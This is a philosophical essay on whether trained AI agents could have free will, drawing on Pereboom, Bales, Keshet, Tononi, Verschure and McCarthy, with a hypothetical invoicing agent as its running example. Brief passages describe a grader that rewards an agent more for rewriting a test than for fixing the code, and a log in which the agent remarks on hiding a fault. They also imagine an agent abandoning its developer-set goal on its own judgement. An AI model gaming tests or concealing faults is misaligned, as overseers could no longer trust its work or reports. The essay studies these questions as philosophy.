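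3. Plum's upbringing trained him to reason in the same way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe who came to reason in the same way without anyone planning it.

Plum meets the conditions compatibilists usually propose for free will. His character is stable, no irresistible desire drives him, he approves of the desires he acts on, and he can respond to reasons, including moral ones. Pereboom expects us to agree that the Plum with the radio-like device isn't responsible. He then argues that no difference between successive cases is big enough to make Plum responsible, so the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. He thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that causes beyond Plum's control determine the killing in all four cases.

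Determinism may not be what makes Plum seem unfree, however. Mele changed the story of the programmed Plum so that his program had a tiny chance, every few seconds, of incapacitating him. It never does, and he kills Ms White. Nothing determined that he would, yet he seems no more responsible than before. Neil Levy suggests that the problem is luck in the traits that make us who we are. Such luck would threaten everyone's free will, whether or not determinism is true.

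### A trained model in Plum's place

Each version of Plum resembles a possible AI agent:

| How Plum comes to reason selfishly | A comparable AI agent |
|---|---|
| Neuroscientists produce his mental states from moment to moment | An engineer alters the model's internal numbers at every step |
| Neuroscientists program him at the start | A developer trains the model towards chosen goals and then leaves it alone |
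| His upbringing trains him | Users correct a model that keeps learning from them |
| Nobody planned it | Training gives the model a goal that nobody intended |

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that someone under direct manipulation isn't exercising intentional agency at all, let alone free agency. That may be true of a model whose numbers an engineer alters at every step, but the invoicing agent is more like the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed and then left alone. If that Plum isn't free, it is hard to see why the agent would be.

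This argument is harder to answer than most objections to free will in AI because it doesn't depend on the agent lacking any ability. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, point out that whenever a critic names something robots can't do, roboticists can promise to build it into the next generation. They therefore grant a future robot everything a critic might ask for, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that the robot still might not be responsible for what it does, because responsibility also depends on how it acquired those capacities.

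*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) borrows from Mele a comparison of two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day because of values she acquired in the normal way. Beth was thriving at a gentler pace until her dean lost patience and hypnotised her into becoming Ann's psychological twin. The two women now have much the same values and abilities, but Ann seems autonomous and Beth doesn't. If that judgement is right, we can't tell whether someone is autonomous just by examining her as she is now. An engineer who examined only the invoicing agent's present abilities would likewise miss something that matters to whether it is autonomous.

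Hakli and Mäkelä apply similar reasoning to groups, which threatens List's parallel between AI systems and corporations. They say a group's members create it for their own purpose, which then becomes the core of the group's values. List cites Kendy Hess, who admits that corporations can look like "puppets" but argues that they act from their own motives and respond to reasons. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is better placed than a company here, because it can at some point act without continuous human control, while a company can act only through its members.

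However, Pereboom's argument is also a problem for the view that people have free will and trained machines don't. It moves in small steps from the programmed Plum to ordinary people, so if every step is sound, the bookkeeper isn't free either. To deny freedom only to the agent, a critic has to find a relevant difference between training and the ordinary causes that made the bookkeeper who she is.

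### Meaning and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, looks for the difference in what goals mean to the one who has them. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues in five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
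3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A state has intentionality, in this sense, if it is about something. Its intentionality is intrinsic if the state means something to whoever is in it, and derived if the meaning comes from other people's interpretation. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people built the thermometer and read it that way. If the room is at 18°C, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. If a woman thinks there is a dog in her yard and there isn't, she is mistaken, because the thought means something to her.

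Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. Training adjusts them to statistical patterns in text, so they relate words only to other words. Drawing a token at random adds variety but doesn't make the model the author of its output. He says the same of models that reason at length before they answer, because they may compare several answers and pick the most common one without seeing any of them as a reason. On this view, only the people who read the log connect the invoicing agent's remark about hiding the fault with honesty.

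He is right that random sampling isn't choice, and both Kane and Pereboom could agree. His account of meaning is less convincing, partly because his description of training is incomplete. He says training uses no sampling and conditions the model on text that people wrote. This is true of training to predict text, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, and the grader often scores them by running the code. After many thousands of attempts, the model has internal states that depend on whether programs work, as well as on which words tend to follow which. That may still not be enough for the states to mean something to the model. Reinforcement learning also gives the company more control over the model's goals, since the company chooses what earns a high score.

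Dennett denied that even people have intrinsic intentionality. He thought our thoughts get their meaning from natural selection, much as an artefact's states get theirs from its designers. Keshet leaves open how intentionality arises and allows that intrinsic intentionality could have a purely physical basis. If it does, explaining how a model computes its next token can't by itself prove that the model means nothing, just as explaining how the bookkeeper's neurons fire can't prove that the bookkeeper means nothing.

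Keshet's better evidence is about behaviour. He says that a model may tell one person that people ought to keep their promises and then justify breaking them to another, without treating either statement as binding. People also contradict themselves, but someone with a commitment will usually try to resolve the contradiction when a friend points it out. An engineer could test a model by showing it both of its answers and checking whether it settles on one for good reasons and then acts accordingly. If models regularly failed this test, that would support Keshet's claim that they lack commitments, while passing would weaken it.

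### Goals that a system cannot give up

Another way to explain the difference is that people can question even their deepest goals. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* is a critique of List's conditions that distinguishes three levels:

- **Functional autonomy:** the system pursues fixed ends flexibly, without anyone controlling it from moment to moment. Self-driving cars and language models doing routine tasks are examples.
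- **Strong free will:** the system can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values.
- **Moral responsibility:** the system is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on reasons, so that praise and blame make sense.

According to the critique, List's conditions amount to functional autonomy, and no present AI system has more than that. List points out that nobody controls everything that shaped them. But according to the critique, the origin of a goal still matters, and a goal that a developer coded doesn't originate with the system, however cleverly the system pursues it. The critique also includes the claim that revising one's ultimate goals requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt, but someone could accept that such revision is necessary without accepting that it requires consciousness or emotions.

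Hakli and Mäkelä tell a story that shows what revising an ultimate goal might look like. A soldier's son adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing he grows uneasy, examines his life, gives up almost everything he used to believe in and becomes a peace activist. We find this easy to believe of a man, but Hakli and Mäkelä wonder whether we can even imagine a robot changing this way.

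A change like this makes the mercenary's new values more his own than the ones his father gave him. It doesn't make him their ultimate source, because the unease that started it also came from somewhere, perhaps his mother or his genes. Kane demands that people originate some of their own ends. Revising goals in the light of values doesn't meet that demand if those values also came from outside, although *The Pragmatist Approach* claims that it does. Kane would also require some of the choices along the way to be undetermined. As a standard, revision therefore suits compatibilists better than libertarians.

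Bales explains how a future AI's goals could undermine its autonomy, without assuming that every designed being lacks autonomy. He imagines AI systems that are about as sophisticated as people, matter morally and have no desires except to serve human beings. They serve gladly and could leave at any time. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, because all their desires depend on somebody else's. Such a system would vacuum only because a person wanted a clean room. Bales compares it to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who chooses her clothes, her guests and her evenings entirely to suit her husband, though even she would have some wishes of her own, unlike the AI.

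Bales also draws on Mele, who distinguishes causing someone to have a desire from compelling her to have it. On Bales's reading, a creator compels a being to have a desire if the being can't in practice get rid of it. People may be born with a few desires like that, such as the desire for food, but they also have many that they can drop. The AI servants have only the desire to serve, and nothing in them would lead them to question it.

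Bales doesn't think design is enough to take away autonomy, and he doubts he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him. He cares whether the designer respected the new being as an agent or made it a tool. This suggests that the invoicing agent's narrow goals are a bigger problem than its origin. If a developer trained it to care about many things and weigh them for itself, Bales's objection would be much weaker, even though all those concerns would still come from training.

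### Whether the past matters

Harry Frankfurt holds that how freely someone acts depends on what goes on inside them at about the time of the act, not on "the origin of the conditions which lead him to choose" (quoted in De Marco and Cyr 2024, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*). On Frankfurt's view, even the Plum with the radio-like device could be responsible, and the invoicing agent's training would not prevent it from being free, though it would still need the right kind of inner states.

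Most people find it hard to accept that Plum is responsible. Michael McKenna tries to make it easier by going through Pereboom's cases in reverse. He says that if we start with an open mind, we have no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum is responsible. If the cases don't differ in any way that matters, we should be equally undecided about the Plum whom neuroscientists control. He adds that some new parents and religious converts report changing drastically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, which are real examples of something close to manipulation. McKenna's argument would also leave us undecided about the trained agent, so it weakens the objection but doesn't show that the agent is free.

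Another of Mele's pairs is a strong example for compatibilists who think the past matters. As a young man, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but had some misgivings, so he freely set out to get rid of them. He succeeded, and now he kills a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until last night, when psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that this fits her values perfectly and does it. Chuck and Sally have very similar motives, but many people would blame only Chuck.

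One explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to judge her own values. This explanation would also apply if a developer retrained an agent that already had settled values and could reflect on them. It is less clear that it applies to a model's first training, because the model probably has no settled values to overwrite. A model trained only to predict text can continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letter equally well. First training is more like Diana's creation of Ernie. De Marco and Cyr observe that Diana bypassed nothing, since she finished her work before Ernie was born. Compatibilists who object to bypassing therefore have a good reason to object to some retraining, but they need another reason to say that a model's original goals are not its own.

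### Training compared with upbringing

The most obvious reply is that people don't choose their upbringing either. The bookkeeper's parents may have praised her for honesty before she could ask why it mattered, and people still consider her honesty her own. A critic could answer that a company's training differs from a parent's in intent, precision or how easily someone can reverse it.

Companies train agents to sell a service, whereas good parents hope their child will flourish. Bales thinks this difference matters because a being made to serve someone has less autonomy than one made for its own good. But De Marco and Cyr's variation on Sally's story suggests that a person can lose responsibility even when nobody intended the change in their values. In their version, an electromagnetic storm changes Natalie's values overnight, just as the psychologists changed Sally's. If Natalie isn't responsible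 for the killing that follows, bad intentions can't fully explain why Sally isn't responsible. Good intentions may not help either, since a hypnotist who made Beth hard-working for her own good would still have hypnotised her.

Precision doesn't separate the two cases well. Diana could predict what Ernie would do thirty years later, but a developer often can't predict what an agent will do next week. Suppose a grader gives one point when a test passes and subtracts 0.01 points for every step. If correcting the code takes 20 steps and rewriting the test takes 5, the repair earns 0.80 points and the cheat earns 0.95. Training would encourage the agent to cheat, although the developer wanted honest repairs. The agent would acquire a goal that nobody chose for it, but the developer's mistake would hardly make that goal more the agent's own. Parents make a similar mistake when they punish a child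 for admitting she broke a vase and so teach her to lie.

A more serious difference is that a developer can reverse changes in a model's goals. Parents lose most of their control over a child as she grows up. If she decides at thirty that her parents were wrong about religion, they can argue with her, but they can't restore the beliefs she had at twelve. A developer that keeps an old copy of a model can go back to it at any time, or retrain the current one until an unwelcome goal disappears. By Dennett's definition of control, the developer still controls the model's goals, even if it leaves them alone for years. Because this control continues after training, even Frankfurt's followers should be concerned if the developer steps in whenever the agent starts to think differently. But a developer could give up its control over copies of the model by releasing the weights. Whether an agent's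 goals are its own would then depend partly on what the developer did after training it.

### Evidence that a system revises its goals for reasons

An agent's opinion of its goals is poor evidence of whether they are its own. A developer could train a model to say, whether or not it was true, that it had thought about its values and accepted them as its own. Diana could have made Ernie say the same. We would learn more from seeing a system abandon or change an important goal because it had found a good reason to.

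Suppose a clinic uses an agent whose developer trained it to put exact invoices above everything else. The agent lists every treatment on the bill so that each total is easy to check. A patient then writes that a relative opened her bill and learned of her illness. The agent might decide that exact, itemised bills are not worth this loss of privacy, and start sending a plain total to patients who prefer one. To have changed its goal and not just its means, the agent would have to accept a real loss of exactness for the sake of privacy, rather than find another way to make the total easy to check.

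A single change of this kind would not be enough, because a prompt can make a language model adopt almost any outlook for a while. The engineer would again need to try bad reasons as well as good ones, this time in equally forceful language. She should also check whether the agent applies its new view to cases the patient never mentioned, such as the names on envelopes, and whether it keeps that view without reminders. The developer should not have rewarded the agent for this change in training. If the weights are fixed, the new goal would exist only in the agent's notes, and deleting them would bring the old goal back, whereas the mercenary would not change back if he lost his diary.

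Even a good result would leave doubt about what had changed. The agent may have picked up a concern for privacy in training, so perhaps it had two goals all along and only discovered that they conflicted. But the mercenary, too, probably had some sympathy for his victims before he gave up killing. If we count his change as a revision of his deepest goals, it would be unfair to demand that an AI system revise its own without relying on anything it had already learned.

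A system that passed such tests would satisfy many of the compatibilists who think an agent must be able to question its goals. It could get rid of a goal its maker gave it, which Bales's servants cannot do, and Keshet would have to explain why responding to reasons in this way was not a form of commitment. Pereboom would not be persuaded, since he already grants that Plum can respond to reasons. Such a system would also create a conflict for its developer, which has good reasons to want an agent's goals to stay as it set them. If the clinic complained about the plain bills, the developer might well treat the agent's change of goal as a fault and train it away.

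## Whether free will needs life or consciousness

An agent that revised its goals for good reasons would still be a program running on chips. It wouldn't eat, grow or heal, and it might not feel anything. Some scientists think facts like these rule out free will in present machines, but they disagree about which ones matter.

### Farnsworth's living wholes

Keith Farnsworth, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, argues in *Can A Robot Have Free Will?* that free will requires a self, because self-determination needs something to do the determining. He also requires that more than one option have some chance of happening and that the agent have an internal way of choosing among them. List also requires options and control, but not a self in Farnsworth's sense.

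Farnsworth holds that an agent has a self only if it is a "Kantian whole", a system whose parts exist for the whole and by means of it. The term comes from Immanuel Kant's description of organisms. A heart pumps blood for the body, and the body feeds and repairs the heart. A bacterium's membrane holds its enzymes together, and the enzymes build the membrane. A car's wheels serve the car, but the car doesn't make or repair them. The invoicing agent does even less for itself, since people built its chips, trained its weights and pay for its electricity.

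Farnsworth also requires at least two nested levels of choice and goal. A bird, for example, might choose which bush to search for berries and also whether to feed or hide. Living organisms are the only systems known to meet all his requirements. *Can A Robot Have Free Will?* suggests that consciousness isn't necessary and that fairly simple creatures may qualify if they can learn, so a worm could have free will while a robot that plays chess and drives a car does not.

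Work on "enactive" AI, which models AI on living things, suggests why self-maintenance might matter. According to *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an organism has to keep itself going, so some things in its surroundings support it and others threaten it. Sugar, for example, is good for a bacterium regardless of what anyone thinks. The paper is about autonomy, not free will, but it helps explain what the invoicing agent may lack. A wrong total is bad for the firm, and similar errors may have earned the model low scores during training, but they don't put the agent's survival at risk.

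It is less clear that self-maintenance gives anyone more control over a choice. Suppose two delivery robots have the same program and sensors, but one makes all its own parts and repairs itself, while the other goes to a garage. Both detect a flooded street, compare two detours and take the shorter one. On Farnsworth's view, only the first robot could be free, even though making its own parts gave it no extra control over the route.

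Farnsworth could answer that a choice needs a self to belong to. This is a difficulty for AI, because thousands of customers may use the same weights, and a firm can copy an agent's notes to another computer in seconds. But we could probably tell agents apart by their tasks and notes, even if none of them is alive. The idea of a Kantian whole therefore seems more useful for explaining what makes an organism one individual than what makes its choices free.

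### Integrated information and causation

In *Only what exists can cause* (2022), Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues tie free will to consciousness rather than life. They rely on integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed to explain consciousness. If the theory is right, they argue, people have genuine free will because the conscious person, rather than her neurons, causes her actions. A typical free choice involves the experiences of imagining alternatives, seeing reasons for one of them, deciding, and controlling the action.

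The theory starts from features that every experience supposedly has: it exists for the person having it, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has a structure. Tononi and colleagues then ask what a physical system would need in order to have the same features. They define physical existence as the power to affect things and be affected by them. A conscious system must have this power within itself, as a whole.

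Integrated information, written φ, measures how much of that power depends on the parts working together. To find it, one cuts the system at its weakest point and sees how much the cut changes. Three pairs of switches give a simplified picture:

- **Each switch copies the other.** A cut in either direction makes a difference, so the pair is integrated.
- **Each switch copies only itself.** A cut between them changes nothing, so φ is zero.
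- **The second switch copies the first, but not the reverse.** Nothing flows back from the second to the first, so a cut in that direction changes nothing, and φ is again zero.

Where systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ exists for itself. Tononi and colleagues call this system a complex, and they think the main complex in a human brain lies mostly towards the back of the cortex. Losing the cerebellum, which has many more neurons than the cortex, doesn't directly cause a loss of consciousness. They attribute this to its wiring, which is modular and runs mainly in one direction. Clinical studies have found that causal interactions within the cortex break down when people lose consciousness. These findings support a link between integration and consciousness, but they don't show whether either is necessary for free will.

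For Tononi, everything else, including rocks, societies and even a person's own body, exists only from the point of view of a conscious observer. So he and Farnsworth disagree about people as well as machines. Farnsworth thinks the free agent is the whole organism, while Tononi thinks it is a conscious being whose physical basis is one part of the brain. On Tononi's view, List's corporations would also lack free will, however well their boards made decisions.

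A conventional computer would also fail. Tononi and colleagues hold that even a computer simulating a person's brain would not genuinely exist or cause anything. Their theory is about how the physical parts affect one another, regardless of what the program achieves. In an ordinary processor, each transistor directly affects only a few others, so on this theory the hardware should divide into many tiny complexes with no large one, and new software wouldn't change the wiring. The invoicing agent would therefore fail, and so would a perfect simulation of the bookkeeper, even if it chose exactly as she does. A machine with physical connections more like those of the cortex might pass.

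Nobody can check this by calculating φ for a real chip. Ten parts can form 1,023 groups, and there are 511 ways to divide the largest group in two. With a hundred parts, there are more than 10²⁹ ways to divide the largest group in two, and a modern chip has billions of transistors. Tononi and colleagues accept that an exhaustive calculation is not feasible, so they infer their claim about computers from the theory and from how engineers build computers.

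Tononi and colleagues disagree with List largely about causation. For List, the agent's goal of correct totals causes the repair if it makes the difference to whether the repair happens. Tononi and colleagues think that only what exists for itself can cause anything in the full sense. They reject theories that, much like List's, call decisions real because we need them to explain behaviour and because many physical arrangements could produce them. In such theories, they say, the particles are still the foundation, so particles settle what happens and nobody has genuine free will.

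List can reply, as with the car's chips, that the exact state of the particles isn't what makes the difference. We also say that a falling rock broke a window, though nobody thinks the rock exists for itself. Tononi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic causes, so they can presumably allow that the rock was a cause in a weaker sense. But the invoicing agent could also cause a repair in that weaker sense, which may be enough for most practical purposes. Many consciousness researchers dispute integrated information theory, and someone who doesn't already accept it has little reason to require intrinsic causation.

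### Verschure's six capacities

Paul Verschure, a neuroscientist at Miguel Hernández University of Elche in Spain, treats free will as a way of controlling behaviour that evolved to help animals deal with each other. In *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), he asks what separates a reflex from a decision like that of Noor Inayat Khan, a British wireless operator in occupied Paris. In 1943 she turned down an offer to bring her home and kept transmitting, which led to her death.

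Verschure's answer is "Responsible Autonomy", which has six parts. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (2026), he proposes that all six are necessary and that each comes in degrees. The university's announcement, *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (RUVID, 2026), illustrates the six parts with a person who finds a lost wallet while hurrying to work.

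| Capacity | What it allows an agent to do | The person who finds the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Think about things that are not in front of it | Pictures the owner discovering the loss |
| Endogenous drive | Act from its own needs and goals | Considers whether returning the wallet will make her late |
| Leeway | Produce several courses of action, including new ones | Could look for the owner, go to the police or post a notice |
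| Normative self-governance | Work out what others expect and hold back impulses | Doesn't keep money that belongs to someone else |
| Diachronic integrity | Keep to commitments over time | Acts as honestly as she has before |
| Experiential ownership | Recognise its decisions and actions as its own | Knows that she is the one deciding |

The second capacity depends most directly on bodily needs. Verschure says a system with this capacity is "moved by its own needs, not by supplied reward". An animal values food or shade because it has to keep its temperature, energy and water within limits. Two other capacities partly rely on the same needs. The agent decides how far to trust its imagination based on how well doing so helps it survive, and it treats other people's norms as social needs that compete with physical ones.

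Verschure doesn't think only living things could have needs. A robot that had to keep its battery charged and its motors cool might have simple needs. Its designer would have chosen them, but an animal doesn't choose its needs either, and Verschure's own model includes settings that come from the genes. So the important difference must be whether a need is tied to keeping the system itself running. A reward for correct invoices isn't tied to that, so the invoicing agent would probably lack endogenous drive even if it worked for months without instructions.

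Verschure's technical definition of experiential ownership requires less than RUVID's description of it as experiencing one's thoughts and actions as one's own, which sounds as if it requires feeling. Under Verschure's definition, the agent has to tell what it caused from what something else caused, by comparing what happened with what it intended and predicted. Suppose a program predicts that a robot arm will move ten centimetres, but somebody pushes the arm and it moves fifteen. The program could attribute the extra five to the push without feeling anything.

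Another part of Verschure's theory concerns consciousness, which he thinks evolved to look back over actions, assign credit and blame, and use the result to guide later choices. An agent can't check an action against a norm at the instant of acting, so it needs a memory in which to replay and compare events. Verschure considers this memory the basis of consciousness. If he is right, a machine with all six capacities would probably have that basis too. But someone could accept the six capacities and still doubt that replaying events is enough to produce experience.

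### Testing the process behind a choice

Verschure proposes replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with a set of tests called the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA). ESRA would test whether a system has the mechanisms that autonomy requires. For each capacity, Verschure gives a measure and says what result would refute his account. Researchers would interfere with the mechanism, check whether the internal measure changed as he predicts, and only then look for a change in behaviour.

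To test the invoicing agent's leeway, an engineer would first look for the process that generates its options. Suppose the agent normally considers correcting the rounding, rewriting the test and asking the firm for advice. If the engineer disrupts the process that generates these options, the agent should consider fewer of them but still remember its instructions. If its log still lists all three while its choices change, she has reason to doubt that the list influenced those choices.

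*Free will is not an illusion*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a similar problem for normative self-governance. A system may follow a rule because it weighs the rule against other aims, or because a filter blocks certain outputs. The behaviour can look the same in both cases, so to tell which is happening, researchers would have to find where the rule affects the decision and change that process. An outsider who can only send messages to a commercial system may learn too little to tell. In that case, the article reports, ESRA would leave the capacity "undetermined".

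ESRA has an advantage over Farnsworth's and Tononi's views because an engineer could carry out parts of it without building a living robot or calculating φ, but most of the experiments haven't been done yet. Verschure says that more than 370 studies, some with robots and patients, have drawn on the wider theory of control behind his model. Those studies are a reason to take the model seriously as an account of how brains control behaviour, but they don't show that all six capacities are necessary for free will.

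List could use some of these tests for his own conditions. Leeway is similar to his requirement of alternatives, and evidence that an option-generating process affects the choice would help show causal control. But he would say that Verschure includes more than free will requires. An agent that can't work out what others expect may be unfit for moral responsibility, but for List that doesn't stop it from choosing.

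### List's separation of free will from consciousness

List separates consciousness from free will in the same way. He treats free will as a third-person notion, meaning that an outside observer can describe all of it. Consciousness is a first-person matter because it consists in what it is like to be a particular subject. None of his three conditions for free will mentions experience.

Consciousness isn't necessary for free will if a zombie that chooses without feeling makes sense, and it isn't sufficient if an experience machine that feels without choosing makes sense. List also warns against confusing free will with the feeling of having it. A person could have that feeling and be wrong, and an unconscious agent could choose without that feeling.

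These cases depend on how List defines free will. Someone who thinks that a free choice must be felt will deny that the zombie has free will. List leaves feeling out because he prefers "thin" definitions, which don't build in answers to other questions, so that researchers can study free will without first solving the problem of consciousness. He accepts that most free agents in the real world may be conscious. With a thin definition, we can ask whether that is a coincidence, which we couldn't do if free will required consciousness by definition.

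List's contrast between a criminal and a sleepwalker raises a harder problem. Sleepwalkers can open doors and walk around furniture, which looks like acting on beliefs and goals. The obvious explanation of why their acts aren't free is that they aren't fully conscious, but List needs a different one. He could say that sleepwalkers hardly respond to new information and don't weigh options, so their beliefs and intentions don't control their behaviour as they would if they were awake. This is plausible, but people who lose consciousness usually lose these abilities too, so it's hard to tell from human cases which loss makes their acts unfree.

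List says that showing free will necessarily requires consciousness would take a proof that intentional agency itself does. Intentional agency is his first condition for free will, so free will would then require consciousness however thin his definition was. The pragmatist critique that links revising one's goals to consciousness doesn't prove this, because an agent might act on beliefs and goals without being able to revise them.

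Tononi and colleagues come closer by saying that meaning, like free will, can only be understood through a theory of consciousness. If nothing can mean anything to an unconscious system, its internal states can't be about invoices or rounding errors, so they aren't beliefs. Keshet's claim that language models lack intrinsic intentionality could lead to the same conclusion if such intentionality requires experience.

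Everyday talk about beliefs counts somewhat against the view that belief requires consciousness. We would still say that the bookkeeper believes the firm's tax is due in January when she is in a dreamless sleep. A defender of the view can reply that this is a belief only because she could wake up and think about it. Neither side has proved its case. The self-driving car's estimate of a collision seems to fit List's definition of a belief without any feeling. His opponents would have to show that the estimate doesn't represent anything, or that his definition leaves out something that every belief has.

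### What ordinary people think

List says that his conditions capture a commonsense understanding of free will, so it matters whether other people share it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers began to study such questions experimentally around the turn of the century. At first they mainly asked whether people thought free will was compatible with determinism.

Verschure reports that people in different cultures largely agree on three elements of free will: being able to choose, acting in line with one's desires, and not being coerced. Consciousness is not one of them, so the results can be read as evidence that common sense agrees with List. But people may take consciousness for granted when they think about other people.

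Studies of how people judge unconscious agents suggest that many assume free will requires consciousness. In 2015 the philosopher Joshua Shepherd compared people's judgements about agents that behaved identically but differed in whether they were conscious. Most participants ascribed free will only to the conscious agents. Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall later asked people about humanoid robots and found that judgements about free will were linked to whether people thought the robots could feel emotions. They suggested that consciousness may be important because nothing can really matter to an agent without it. The broadly negative public view that Astobiza reported is consistent with these findings.

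Results like Shepherd's are a problem for List's claim that his account captures common sense. If people deny that an agent has free will only because it feels nothing, his three conditions leave out something people require. But participants who are told that a robot isn't conscious may also conclude that it doesn't understand what it is doing or has no goals of its own. Researchers would have to separate these ideas, for example by asking participants whether the robot has beliefs and could have chosen differently. If people said yes to both and still denied that the robot had free will, that would be much stronger evidence against List's claim.

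List could then say that his definition improves on the ordinary one, as biologists improved on the ordinary idea of a fish when they excluded whales. He would have to defend the change by showing that it is useful, and he could rely less on common sense.

Surveys can't settle whether a machine meets either definition. Participants in these experiments accept the story's description of an imaginary robot, including whether it is conscious, but nobody can observe such facts directly in a real one. Opinion about language models may also change as people get used to them, without any change in the models. Even if every customer of the firm believed the invoicing agent had free will, an engineer would still have to find out whether its goals affected the repair.

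## Whether a deterministic program could have done otherwise

Even if the engineer finds that the goal of correct totals affected the invoicing agent's repair, a critic can object that the agent ran from seed 1 and every run from seed 1 ends in the repair, so it never had another option. Compatibilists who follow Dennett on Luther can ignore this objection, because they don't think a free act needs an alternative. Anyone who thinks it does need one has to explain how a program could have done something else when every step was fixed. McCarthy, Taylor and Dennett, and List have each offered an explanation, but they mean different things by "could".

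### What an automaton can do

The problem arose early in AI research as a practical one. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program to decide what to do by working out the results of the actions it can take. This required an exact meaning of "can" that applied to a deterministic machine.

They describe the world as a set of connected automata. Each automaton has a state, which changes at every tick of a clock according to a fixed rule, and sends signals to the others. To find out what an automaton p can do, we disconnect its output lines and send signals of our own choosing to the rest of the system in their place. In situation s, p can bring about a condition π, written can(p, π, s), if some sequence of these signals would lead to a state that meets π, whether or not p will actually send that sequence.

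In their example, three automata all start in state 0:

- Automaton 1 sends the number 2 at the first tick and 1 at every later tick.
- Automaton 2 adds two things to its state at every tick: the number from Automaton 1, and twice the number from Automaton 3.
- Automaton 3 always sends 0.

At the first tick, Automaton 2 goes from state 0 to state 2, and since it only ever adds, it will never be in state 1. But if Automaton 1 had sent 1 instead of 2, Automaton 2 would have gone to state 1. So Automaton 1 can put Automaton 2 in state 1, but it won't. Automaton 3 can't, because the 2 from Automaton 1 takes Automaton 2 past state 1 whatever Automaton 3 adds.

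We can treat the invoicing agent in the same way. If an engineer disconnects it and types a command in its place that edits the test, the test changes, so the agent can rewrite the test. If the firm had removed the agent's permission to edit tests, no command would work, so the agent couldn't rewrite the test. In this sense, an agent's abilities depend on its place in the world, not on what is inside it. In *Free Will, Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) gives the example of East Germany, which took away many of its citizens' choices without taking away any freedom they might get from quantum mechanics.

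Oddly, the definition implies that the agent can apparently log in to the firm's bank account, because some sequence of characters is the password. McCarthy and Hayes noticed the same problem with people. If we disconnect a man at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we disconnect the nerves to his muscles, his muscles limit what he can do, but he can still ride a unicycle without having learned. If we disconnect only the part of him that makes decisions and leave his knowledge in place, he can't dial the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it.

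McCarthy and Hayes conclude that there is no single best meaning of "can". For the invoicing agent, the last of these cuts seems the most useful. An engineer could write "I will rewrite the test" into the agent's log and let the model continue from there. If the agent then made the edit competently, it could rewrite the test once it had decided to. If she wrote "I will log in to the bank", the agent would presumably fail because it doesn't have the password.

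### Options that a planning program won't take

McCarthy took the phrase "I can, but I won't" from his four-year-old daughter. He thought a useful robot would need to represent the same idea. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) explains why by dividing a decision into two parts. The first lists the available actions and what each would lead to, without specifying which will happen. The second picks the action with the preferred result.

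His example is a greedy man called John, who can take one action that would leave him with $2 million or another that would leave him with $1 million. The list of actions and results is a non-deterministic theory, since it allows either outcome. If we add John's preference for more money, it follows that he will take the first action. The process is deterministic, but it would not work without the second action on the list, because John would have nothing to compare the first with. He also can't list only the action he will take, because he hasn't yet worked out which one that is.

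A program also needs such options to learn from mistakes. If the invoicing agent's repair breaks last year's accounts, the agent has to be able to work out that it could have asked the firm first, and that asking would have avoided the damage.

McCarthy judges free will partly by how a program selects its actions. A noughts and crosses program can compare its possible moves or look up each position in a table. Both versions may play identically, but he thinks only the first has this simple kind of free will. His notion is also narrower than Dennett's idea of avoiding harm. A blink protects the eye without comparing options, whereas a walker who weighs the risk of scratched eyes before pushing through a bush is making a choice.

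He suggests an experiment to test whether apes compare consequences. An ape moves a lever left or right to release a prize, which bounces off six baffles and ends up with that ape or a rival. The baffles can be set in 64 ways. If the ape trains on 32 of them and then succeeds with the other 32 without further trial and error, it is probably following the prize's path in its mind. A similar test with unfamiliar combinations could help show whether a language-model agent works out the results of its options or repeats familiar solutions.

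McCarthy explains why even a deterministic program has to treat several options as open, but his definition won't satisfy an incompatibilist. Under that definition, we find out what Automaton 1 can do by replacing its signals with our own. The incompatibilist wants to know whether Automaton 1 could have sent a 1 *with its own mechanism in place*, and it couldn't. This probably wouldn't have bothered McCarthy, who wanted to build better robots and said he wouldn't try to console people who find determinism distressing.

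### Taylor and Dennett's chess programs

Christopher Taylor and Dennett keep the mechanism the same and change the circumstances slightly. They imagine two chess programs playing each other repeatedly on one computer. The games differ because the programs use a pseudo-random number generator, but restarting the computer in the same state produces exactly the same series of games.

Suppose the program that lost the twelfth game never castled, and that castling would have saved it. Boylston Chess Club's *Chess, Artificial Intelligence and Free Will?* (2005) quotes the AI researcher David McAllester, who says that a program could have made any legal move, which would include castling if it was legal. But this doesn't tell us whether the program was any good at finding that move.

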